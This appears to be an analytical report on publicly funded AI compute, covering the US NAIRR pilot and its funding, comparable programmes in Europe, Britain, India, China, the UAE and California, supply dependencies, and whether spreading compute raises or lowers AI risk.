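NSF launched a much smaller pilot in January 2024 with ten other agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits, according to Stanford Research Computing's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. President Biden had ordered the pilot in Executive Order 14110, but an NSF spokesman confirmed to FedScoop that it continued after Trump repealed the order. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a lasting NAIRR, and NSF invited proposals for a "lean and sustainable" centre to run it.

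On 1 September 2026 NSF gave the job to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The new centre will coordinate the suppliers, build a single website for users, train them and gradually take over running the pilot. Its listed duties do not include buying computers. Its $7 million a year is roughly an eighth of the operating budget the task force proposed, though the true gap is somewhat smaller because NSF also supports separate teams that run parts of the pilot.

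Congress has not yet passed a law establishing the NAIRR. Members first introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would make it permanent, in 2023. A House committee approved the current House version 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, warned the committee that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The full House had not voted on the bill by early September, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a matching bill in April, according to their announcement, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026). That bill went to committee the same day.

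Passing the act would not pay for any chips, because Congress authorizes programmes and appropriates money in separate laws. Under the 2023 text, computing resources would be provided only "subject to the availability of appropriations". Congress has not appropriated money on the scale of the task force's plan, which would have cost about $430 million a year on average. NSF puts its total investment in AI at over $700 million a year, so it could hardly fund the plan from its existing budget without giving up much of its other AI research. In August 2026 NSF did announce $100 million for state and regional computing hubs, which the operations centre will help connect to the NAIRR.

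### Who gets computing time

University supercomputing centres supply most of the pilot's best publicly funded hardware. The table shows the machines with Nvidia's H100, or a version that Nvidia combines with its own processor. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed these machines in January 2026.

| Machine | Operator | H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
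| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications, Illinois | 456 |
| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 |
| Total | | 1,360 |

The pilot also offers about 900 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, some even older chips, and experimental processors from companies such as Cerebras and Graphcore. Microsoft and IBM provide cloud computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic provide access to their models.

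Researchers and teachers at American universities, nonprofits and government bodies can apply to use the NAIRR, as can start-ups and small businesses that hold a federal grant. Applicants must work in the US, but they need not be citizens to use most machines. They write up to three pages on the purpose of the project and the number of chip-hours it needs. At least two reviewers judge whether the plan is feasible, whether the team is ready to start and whether the project needs the NAIRR. A committee matches accepted projects to machines and may reduce the chip-hours requested. The process takes up to three months. Projects have a year to use their time and must make their results openly available. The NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* for the first round in 2024 set a limit of six months. Beginners can get up to three months on one machine through a shorter application, which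 reviewers answer within two weeks.

Requests have no fixed upper limit. But the pilot does not pay for the research itself, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* tell applicants to bring their own funding, so the free compute is of little use to a team that cannot pay its staff. Some applicants lost their funding after April 2025, when NSF began cancelling grants that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency considered too focused on diversity. The cancelled work included research on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

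By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects and thousands of students and other users, by NSF's count. Bruch reports about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states. These figures show that many people want free compute, but not how many of the projects would have gone ahead without the pilot. The task force wanted outside evaluators for questions like this.

Dahan and colleagues describe some typical uses. A medical team might train a model to detect disease in a large collection of scans. In their sample application for a university course, 150 students each use a large AI chip for 20 hours on a final project, a total of 3,000 chip-hours. The example closest to AI safety is benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security and trustworthiness. Improving AI security and trust is also one of the pilot's priorities.

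Evaluation of this kind needs little compute. Suppose a team wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each from an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, that takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A server with eight H100s, running at 40 percent of its rated speed, would finish the job in about 17 hours. At a tenth of that efficiency, it would still take only about a week. Independent safety researchers can therefore do serious work on the NAIRR. To test the leading closed models, though, they still need access from OpenAI or Anthropic.

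### How large a model the NAIRR could train

Nagar and Eaves put the pilot's total speed at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which they equate to about 5,000 H100s. They do not show how they calculated this. The machines in the table provide just over a quarter of the total, and the A100s add the equivalent of perhaps 300 more H100s. The rest presumably came from company clouds, government laboratories and other kinds of chip. Nvidia, Amazon and Google had all paused their cloud contributions by January 2026, so the total may now be lower.

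If all 5,000 chips could work on one model for 90 days, at a realistic 40 percent of their rated speed, they would perform

3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ s ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and is about an eighth of the 10²⁶-operation reporting threshold in Biden's order. AI labs rarely disclose the compute behind their newest models, but the size of their clusters gives some idea. On the same assumptions, Colossus as it stood in March 2025 would have performed about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or fifty times as much. By December 2025, OpenAI was using almost nine times as many H100-equivalents as Colossus had chips in March.

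In practice the NAIRR's limit is far lower, because its machines are at separate sites and cannot easily train one model together. During training, groups of chips process different examples at the same time, and after each step they have to combine their corrections to the model before any can continue. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the corrections amount to 200 gigabytes, which take 16 seconds to send between two sites over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. If each step covers 10 million tokens, training on 10 trillion tokens takes a million steps, and sending the corrections would add 185 days to the calculation time. Inside a supercomputer, many fast links work in parallel and reduce this delay to a small part of the total training time.

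The sites also have different chips, so fast machines would wait for slow ones, and each site has its own schedule, software and security rules. A company that splits a training run among its own data centres can install matching hardware and dedicated links between them. Researchers have developed methods that help by exchanging corrections less often, but the pilot advises applicants to choose a single machine unless their work specifically needs several. The House Science Committee amended the CREATE AI Act to make the NAIRR's resources interoperable, which should make it easier to move a project between sites but won't speed up the links.

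The largest single machine is therefore a more realistic measure. Vista would need more than nine months to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and no one else could use it during that time. Colossus could do the same work in under a day.

The pilot provides capacity but very little capability, in the task force's terms. It has supported about 360 projects a year. If those projects divided 5,000 H100s equally, each would have about 14 chips year-round. The actual number is smaller because NSF also allocates some of the same machines through another programme, ACCESS. A team with a dozen chips can adapt an existing model to a new purpose or test one thoroughly, which is a large improvement for a group with no chips of its own.

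Full funding would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip. At that price, a single $750 million round would buy about 21,000 chips if none of the money went to data or software. Installed at one site, those chips could perform almost 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. But the task force wanted to divide the money among many suppliers, partly because researchers have different needs. Dividing it also makes the NAIRR less dependent on any one company, but leaves it without a machine large enough for a big training run.

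### The case against the NAIRR

The AI Now Institute opposed the NAIRR before the task force had written its plan. Its main statement of this objection is *Democratize AI?* (2021), written with Data & Society, another research group that studies technology's effects on society, in response to the task force's request for comments. *Democratize AI?* argues, as AI Now later did in *Artificial Power*, that public money would end up with the dominant technology companies. It reasons that no institution independent of those companies could build computing infrastructure on the necessary scale within the next few years, and that regulating the companies would then become harder.

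The objection also concerns influence over research. Cloud providers supply the software and working environment in which people do AI research, so academics who moved to their clouds would adopt the companies' tools and perhaps their priorities. AI Now Institute and Data & Society also complained that the plan treated AI research as something that needs huge amounts of data and computation, although a historian or lawyer who studies the effects of AI gains nothing from a supercomputer. The two organizations wanted the money to go to scholarships, neglected fields of research and public control over AI. They also asked the task force to recommend pausing the project until it had solved the privacy problems of sharing government data. After the pilot began, Sarah Myers West, who co-wrote AI Now's 2023 report on compute, again questioned the project's aims in an interview for Marketplace's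 *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

Supporters at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which had led the campaign for the NAIRR, replied in The Hill that the government should buy cloud credits at first while building a public cloud for the long term. They were also responding to free-market critics, who thought companies should simply give academics credits. But the institute's director, John Etchemendy, had earlier told the journal Science that building a supercomputer centre would be a "huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. AI Now quoted him as evidence that the reliance on cloud credits would last. The task force's plan to buy new machines every two years is a good but expensive answer to Etchemendy's objection.

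The task force's main safeguard against capture was using many suppliers. Federal agencies would select them through funding competitions, and an independent organization would coordinate them without owning all the hardware. Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) reported that third parties would own most of the resources. Having many suppliers protects the NAIRR if any one company raises its prices or leaves. It does less to address AI Now's concern, because the government could buy from five large cloud companies and still send all its money to the firms that AI Now wants to restrain.

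So far AI Now's prediction has been only partly right. The pilot has not mainly been a way to pay cloud companies, because university centres run the main publicly funded machines and firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia have donated cloud credits and other resources. But public money does go to Nvidia, which designed every chip in the table. Companies that donate compute can also stop, as the three paused contributions show, whereas a paid contract would have obliged the suppliers to deliver.

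Companies also have some influence over how the pilot uses the resources they contribute. Every supplier has a representative on the committee that matches projects to machines. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the private partners, which matters if they plan to look for flaws in a partner's product.

The NAIRR reduces one problem that AI Now itself raised, the "hardware lottery" that Vipra and West worried about. Researchers can use the pilot's experimental processors to try ideas that run badly on Nvidia's hardware. This takes only a few machines, so it doesn't depend on the NAIRR becoming much larger.

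Sitaraman and Pascal call the NAIRR small and share AI Now's complaint that it is "not truly public", because it relies on the dominant AI companies for some of its compute. They conclude that the government should own more of the infrastructure and employ more people to run it, whereas AI Now doubted that large-scale AI was the right thing to fund. More funding could reduce the reliance on those companies if the government spent it on its own machines, but it would add to AI Now's concern.

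### Cloud prices and dependence on private AI

The NAIRR puts almost no pressure on cloud prices. It does not sell compute, and most companies cannot use it, so Amazon has no reason to fear that a bank or an AI lab will switch. NSF could create part of a benchmark at little cost by publishing what a chip-hour costs at each university centre, including power and staff. Other agencies could then compare that figure with their contractors' prices. Klosowski suggests that universities lend one another spare computing time and agree in advance on who pays for electricity and staff, which would require similar cost accounting. University centres might not be cheaper, because although they don't need to make a profit, they buy far fewer chips than Microsoft does.

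The NAIRR is far too small to rival private AI development. Its capacity, equivalent to 5,000 H100s, is about one four-thousandth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and a thousandth of what Google owned. No government could rely on it to develop a replacement for a frontier model.

Running a model takes much less computing power than training one. At a tenth of their rated speed, the same chips could run an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters and produce roughly 160 million 1,000-token answers a day. A public cluster of this size could therefore keep many government services going if a private supplier cut them off, which is the danger that most concerns Sitaraman and Pascal. However, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and American defence and intelligence agencies are unlikely to trust them with sensitive work. The NAIRR is also not set up to replace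 an agency's AI supplier in an emergency. It allocates time to research projects and courses for a year at most, and the agency would have to apply like everyone else.

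## Public and sovereign compute in states and other countries

The NAIRR mostly borrows time on machines that universities, agencies and companies already run. Other governments buy their own supercomputers, subsidise researchers who rent from private suppliers, connect a country's data centres into one network, or invite American companies to build on their territory. Besides cheap research time, many of them want sovereign compute, meaning computing power under their own jurisdiction or control, so that no foreign company or government can take it away.

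### Machines that governments own

The EU and its member states buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). Nagar and Eaves put its budget at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Researchers at universities and public bodies can apply for free computing time. Companies can apply too if they agree to publish their results.

Its fastest machine, JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 class, almost 18 times as many as the five American university machines combined. It came fifth in the November 2026 edition of the TOP500 list, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The list ranks machines by a test of scientific calculation and leaves out most company clusters, so fifth place overstates JUPITER's position in AI. If all its chips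 worked on one model for 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would perform

24,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ s ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is about six times what the whole NAIRR pilot could do on the same assumptions, and three-quarters of the reporting threshold in Biden's order. But climate scientists and physicists also need JUPITER, and they are unlikely to give it up for three months. A second machine of this class, Alice Recoque, is due in France in 2027.

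Since late 2024 the undertaking has also set up AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer with staff who help companies use it. EuroHPC JU (2026) counted 19 of them, plus 13 "antennas" that connect users elsewhere to a factory's computers. The factories' support is free for start-ups and small businesses. Nagar and Eaves ask whether public compute should serve such companies. They argue for public compute because it supports research that everyone can use, but a start-up keeps the profit from its product. A government that gives start-ups free compute therefore needs another justification, such as building up an industry that can compete with American suppliers.

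The British programme is smaller. The government put £300 million into the UK AI Research Resource, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, a group that campaigns for public compute in California. Researchers apply for free time, and some competitions are open to smaller companies. Most of the capacity is in Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 H100-class Nvidia chips. It opened fully in July 2025, the same month the government published a compute roadmap promising to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be roughly 110,000 such chips, equivalent to about 6 percent of the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025.

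American states have started even smaller. New York's Empire AI is a $400 million consortium of universities, according to an opinion article in CalMatters (2025). Its first machine had only about a hundred H100s, though the consortium has since bought faster hardware. Researchers at member institutions can use Empire AI for what the state calls responsible AI research. Utah is paying for a machine that will give the University of Utah 3.5 times its previous computing capacity, and the university expects start-ups and teachers to benefit as well as researchers.

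### Europe's planned gigafactories

None of these machines could train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but the EU's planned gigafactories are supposed to. The EU first planned five and in July 2026 invited bids for up to seven, each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that each would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU. The EU and national governments would contribute about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. If all seven open at the minimum size, the budget comes to about €43,000 per chip, which is plausible for a complete data centre.

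Most of this money is not yet certain. Stan found that governments had firmly committed only about €1 billion, which at the same cost per chip would pay for some 23,000 chips, roughly as many as JUPITER has. Industry interest is less of a problem, as an earlier consultation drew 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*.

Private consortia will build and run the gigafactories, so they are not public compute in the way JUPITER is. According to the EuroHPC JU's answers to applicants, bidders can choose whether governments pay part of the construction cost or promise to buy computing time once the site is running, which is called off-take. Off-take protects taxpayers if a consortium never finishes its data centre, but a government that fixes the price in advance may overpay if compute becomes cheaper. If governments received time in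 proportion to their €10 billion, they would control a third of the capacity and investors would decide how to use the rest.

Start-ups, larger companies, universities and public authorities are all supposed to get access to the EU's AI gigafactories, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). The terms will depend on the winning bids, which have not been selected yet. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) announced an extension in November and lists deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027.

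### Subsidised rental in India

India's government provides compute through private data centres rather than waiting for new ones to be built. Its IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, has a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion), with about 44 percent for compute. Data-centre companies bid to supply chips, and the government asks the other bidders to match the lowest bid for each type. Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies then rent the chips through a common website, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the price.

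By late 2025 the government counted about 38,000 chips in the scheme, at an average price to users of around ₹65 an hour, or 75 US cents. The average covers chips of very different speeds, so an H100 costs more. If ₹65 is what remains after the full subsidy, the unsubsidised price is about ₹108 and the government pays ₹43. Running every chip all year would then cost it

38,000 × 8,760 hours × ₹43 ≈ ₹14 billion,

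or about ₹1,400 crore. The compute budget would last a little over three years at that rate.

The scheme can also concentrate its resources on a single project. It promised Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, 4,096 H100s for six months to train an Indian language model. That is more high-end hardware than any machine in the NAIRR pilot has, and India obtained it without building a data centre. But when the contract ends, the government owns none of the hardware, and the suppliers can rent the chips to someone else.

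### China's computing network

China's government tries to direct computing power owned by many bodies. It launched the National Integrated Computing Power Network in 2021. Nagar and Eaves describe its core as a grid of AI centres, data centres and supercomputers, led by Huawei and the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. Universities and companies pay to use it, much as they pay for water or electricity. A related programme called "East Data, West Computing" designates eight hubs and puts many of the data centres in western provinces, where clean power is cheaper.

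A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a request from Shanghai to a data centre 2,000 kilometres away takes at least 20 milliseconds to make the round trip. That delay makes no difference to a training run that lasts a month, but it can matter in trading or industrial control. The network can therefore send whole training jobs west, but it can't easily combine chips in several provinces to train one model, for the same reason that the NAIRR can't easily combine chips at its different sites.

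No single budget covers the network. The Chinese government says direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan, about $6 billion, by mid-2024. Cities have added more than 30 AI computing centres of their own. Huawei has already used state machines for commercial research, training some of its Pangu models on Peng Cheng Laboratory's supercomputers.

### National data centres that American companies run

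The United Arab Emirates has moved faster to get a large data centre. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 agreed to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle would operate using Nvidia chips. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The full site would draw more than three times as much power as Colossus did in March 2025. No public programme outside China has planned a site that large.

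The US government decides how many chips the project receives. In November 2025 it approved the export of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42, subject to security and reporting conditions, and gave the Saudi company Humain a similar allowance. The site is in the Emirates and subject to Emirati law, but American companies run the computers and an American agency licenses the hardware. Whether this counts as sovereign compute depends on whether a state cares more about where the machines are or who controls them.

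### California's unfunded cluster

California has enacted a law for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but has not built it. State senator Scott Wiener first proposed CalCompute in SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom objected to regulating models by their size, not to public compute. Wiener revived CalCompute in SB 53, which also places safety duties on AI labs, and Newsom signed that bill in September 2025.

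CalCompute's design is more independent of commercial cloud companies than most. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires it to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to run it, so the state could not simply buy credits from Amazon. The University of California should host it if possible and may accept private donations for it. A consortium of 14 unpaid members must first write a plan. Four come from universities and national laboratories, four are technical experts, three represent labour organizations, and three are public-interest representatives, such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The plan, due by 1 January 2027, must cover costs, funding, governance, and how to choose users, and describe in detail any partnership with a technology company.

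Under the section's last clause, all of this takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money, which it seems not to have done. In spring 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition reported that nobody had been appointed to the consortium because there was no appropriation. The California Senate's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of the budget that took effect in July, lists no money for CalCompute. Neither does the State of California's *General Government and Statewide Issues*, a chapter of the official budget summary, although it lists $1 million to extend Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees. Both are summaries and could omit a small item. But in August the state's register of official reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still listed no report as filed, and without a consortium the work can hardly be finished by January 1.

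Supporters have overstated what the law does. The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), a press release from an affiliate of one of the bill's sponsors, announced that California had an investment in computing power and that CalCompute would "dilute this concentrated market". Marketplace (2025) more accurately called CalCompute an initiative to look into building a cluster. The coalition is now writing its own version of the report. On a fundraising page under the name CalCompute, it asked for $3,700 for language models and $10,000 for compute.

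Californian universities already share some hardware. Pacific Wave's *The CENIC AI Resource Powers Diverse Disciplines at CENIC Member Campuses* describes more than 1,000 graphics chips in campus machine rooms that members of the state's academic network can use for free. These chips belong to a national pool of 1,465, of which researchers used about 800 on an average day in 2025. Use of little more than half the pool suggests that the number of chips is not the only obstacle. Researchers may need faster chips, or more of them in one place, than scattered campus machines can offer.

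California's community colleges may build public AI computing before the state does. Echelman (2026), in *Why some California colleges are creating their own AI data centers*, reports that the colleges want $21 million next year for a more independent AI network, at what they call a fraction of the commercial cost. The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum of $10 per user per month. At that price, ChatGPT for two million students would cost $240 million a year. The colleges' claim is plausible if students use the service lightly, but $21 million would not buy enough chips for two million heavy users.

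### What a public machine can produce

Switzerland offers the clearest example of a large language model from public hardware. In September 2025 the federal technology institutes in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open-weight model in two sizes. The larger has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages. By the usual approximation, this took

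6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The team used up to 4,096 H100-class chips in Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, that many chips would need about 44 days, or 4.3 million chip-hours, to do the calculation. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $9 million, which many governments could afford, though the figure excludes staff, failed runs and the time that real projects lose to faults.

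Apertus is far from the frontier. Its training took about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in Biden's order, and the best open-weight models from China are much more capable. But the Swiss team also published its training code and methods and explained how it selected its data, which the leading labs don't. Researchers can use Apertus to study how training data affects a model's behavior, and a Swiss office can run it on its own computers without sending documents abroad. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model takes 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s.

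A finished open-weight model is also harder to take away than the machine that trained it, because neither Nvidia nor the US government can recall the file once people have copied it. A state that fears losing access to foreign AI could therefore gain some security from a modest public machine if it uses the machine to train a useful model before any crisis.

### Who could cut off the compute

Claims of independence are easier to judge one dependency at a time. The table shows who could cut off new chips, software or power, or interrupt daily service, for one example of each mechanism and for CalCompute as the law describes it.

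| Case | New chips | Software updates | Power | Daily service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (state-owned) | Nvidia, US government | Nvidia | German suppliers | Public research centre |
| IndiaAI (subsidised rental) | Chip designers, US government | Chip designers | Indian suppliers | Private data-centre companies |
| China's network | US government for foreign chips, Huawei for its own | Huawei, for its own chips | Chinese suppliers | State bodies and Chinese companies |
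| Stargate UAE (American-run) | Nvidia, US government | Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle | Emirati suppliers | OpenAI, Oracle |
| CalCompute (not built) | Chip designers | Chip designers | Californian suppliers | University of California |

Outside China, every programme depends on American chip designers, and a European order to AMD instead of Nvidia would not change that. This dependence exposes these programmes to US export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. It exempted 18 close allies, but not Switzerland, India, the Emirates or several EU members, including Poland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

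An owner who loses access to new chips can keep using the old ones. If 5 percent of a machine's chips failed each year and could not be replaced, 81 percent would still work after four years. But if the world's stock of compute doubled every year, the machine's share of it would fall to about a twentieth of its original level in that time. An embargo on chips therefore works slowly, and harms a state that wants to stay near the frontier much more than one that wants to keep a hospital system running.

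Software is similar. CUDA runs on local machines without Nvidia's ongoing permission, so existing programs would continue to work. Without updates, though, operators could not fix security flaws, and new models might not run. Power is mostly under local control in all five cases, although a country that imports fuel also depends on its fuel suppliers.

The mechanisms differ most in who controls the daily service, because an operator can cut off a customer within minutes. After the US imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, but the incident worried European officials, who saw that American sanctions could affect a person in The Hague through an American supplier. OpenAI's and Oracle's customers in Abu Dhabi face this risk from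 day to day, but JUPITER's users don't, because German public employees run the machine.

China has gone through an actual cut-off. TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in 2020 because of American rules, and since 2022 the US has restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips. Chinese buyers hoarded the weaker chips they could still get, which Nagar and Eaves take as a sign of shortage. Chinese labs have still stayed close to the frontier, but China had a large electronics industry and a domestic chip designer to fall back on, so Switzerland and India could not expect to do as well.

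### Where the subsidy goes

The AI Now Institute's warning that public compute sends money to the dominant companies also applies to most of these programmes. Suppose, for illustration, that AI servers make up 60 percent of a gigafactory's cost. Seven sites with a total budget of €30 billion would then spend €18 billion on servers, mostly on American chips, while governments contribute only €10 billion.

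A subsidy can also raise prices. When a government pays part of the bill for every buyer in a market, the share of the subsidy that buyers keep is roughly

supply response / (supply response + demand response),

where each response is the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1 percent. If sellers respond three times as strongly as buyers, buyers keep three-quarters of the subsidy. If the world's chip factories are already full, the supply response is close to zero, and almost all the money ends up with sellers as higher prices. India's programme is too small to move the world price of chips, and its bidding rules restrain its own suppliers. But in a shortage the chips that it rents for a start-up may simply be chips that another customer would have used.

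European AI companies have a related worry about sovereignty. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 companies, supports the gigafactories but asks officials to protect European sovereignty when they choose the winning consortia. A consortium that depended on an American cloud provider could meet the target for chips and still leave its customers exposed to that provider's decisions.

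Defenders of these programmes can reply that even partial control improves a state's negotiating position. Suppose a foreign provider handles all of a government's AI work and an interruption would cost €100 million a week. If public machines could take over the most urgent fifth of the work, which accounts for €70 million of that loss, an interruption would cost only €30 million a week, and the provider would have less leverage. To keep essential services going, the government needs enough spare machines, trained staff and a tested model, but it doesn't need to match the provider's size. A public supercomputer that researchers have fully booked can provide this backup only if officials have the right to interrupt their work.

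The reply is weaker for chips than for cloud services. Quartz (2026) reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states have signed up to act jointly. Buying together from three competing suppliers should get them a better price, but it protects them much less against an embargo, because all three companies are American and must obey the same export rules.

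## Whether spreading compute raises or lowers AI risk

Antitrust remedies and public compute would both increase the number of organizations that own or can use a large supply of chips. This could raise the risk of AI accidents and misuse, because inspectors would have more sites to monitor, more people could build or run a dangerous model, developers might race each other harder, and thieves would have more places to steal a model from. Keeping compute concentrated is also dangerous. Whoever controls the leading AI systems might use them to seize power, a single error could affect everyone, and too few outsiders would be able to check the labs' work.

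### The many-actors argument

The simplest argument against spreading compute is arithmetical. Suppose that n organizations each run AI projects that could cause a disaster, such as losing control of a powerful system, and that each has a probability p of doing so. The probability that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

probability of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2 percent, the total is about 10 percent for 5 organizations and 64 percent for 50.

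This calculation treats the failures as independent, but labs copy each other's methods and buy the same chips, so they may share a flaw. Suppose half of each organization's risk comes from a flaw common to all of them and half from its own mistakes. The total risk is then about 6 percent for 5 organizations and 40 percent for 50. If all the risk came from the common flaw, the total would be 2 percent however many organizations there were.

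The calculation also assumes that p stays the same as n grows. If regulators divide a fixed stock of chips among more owners, each owner can run fewer large projects, so p should fall. It would have to fall to about 0.2 percent to keep the total risk from 50 organizations at 10 percent. Competition could instead raise p. If all 50 skimped on safety tests and p doubled to 4 percent, the total risk would reach 87 percent. A single organization without competitors would be as dangerous as the original five combined if secrecy and a lack of critics raised its p to 10 percent.

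Finally, n should include only organizations with enough compute to cause a disaster. A university with a dozen chips adds nothing to the risk if a dangerous model takes a hundred thousand. If 45 of the 50 organizations are like that university, only the other five count, and the total risk is still 10 percent. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much compute a dangerous model needs, and that amount is falling.

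### Cheaper training and the spread of capabilities

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give two reasons why training gets cheaper. Chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance. They write

performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment)),

where fₕ converts dollars into operations and fₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5.

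These improvements have an access effect, which is that more people can afford any given level of performance, and a performance effect, which is that everyone gets more performance for the same money. If models gain some dangerous ability once they pass a certain level of performance, a frontier lab reaches that level first, a medium-sized company later, and eventually a person with a small budget. By the time the company gets there, the lab may have found something more dangerous.

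The price performance of AI chips has doubled about every two years. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that language model algorithms become twice as efficient every 8.4 months, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months. Together, the two trends cut costs by a factor of about 800 over five years, so a $100 million training run would then cost about $125,000.

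The same estimate gives a rough idea of when public research compute might become dangerous. In March 2025, Colossus could do about fifty times as much training in 90 days as the whole NAIRR pilot could with all its chips working together. Better algorithms alone would close that gap in about four years, or two and a half to six years across the estimate's full range. The pilot could then use its existing chips to train a model as capable as one that needed all of Colossus in 2025. Antitrust and public compute may speed up the access effect, but it would continue without them.

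By the time a capability spreads, large investors will have developed more advanced ones, and they have raised their spending faster than anyone else, which widens their lead. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should watch these investors most closely and require them to warn of dangerous capabilities. Society could use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it. The best models could help, for instance by finding and fixing security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But a better model is little help where attack is much easier than defence. For example, even a model that predicts toxicity very well may not find a cure for a poison that a weaker model helped to design.

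Some dangerous models may also need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. A server with eight H100s could do that much computation in about nine hours at 40 percent of its rated speed. Pilz and colleagues warn that tools like AlphaFold could help people develop biological weapons. Concentrating control of large clusters offers almost no protection against models that take so little compute to train.

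### Open-weight models and attackers without clusters

People who can download a finished model don't have to train one, but they do have to wait for it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the wait by counting the days between each major open-weight release and the first public closed model that had reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No open-weight model had overtaken it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

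The measured lag between open models and the frontier depends on the test. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data and inflate scores. Labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true lag is probably longer than any of these figures.

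Even ten months is far less than the years a small organization would have to wait to train such a model itself. A developer also cannot take back weights it has released. For most people who want to misuse AI, the number of organizations with large clusters therefore matters less than whether one of them publishes its weights.

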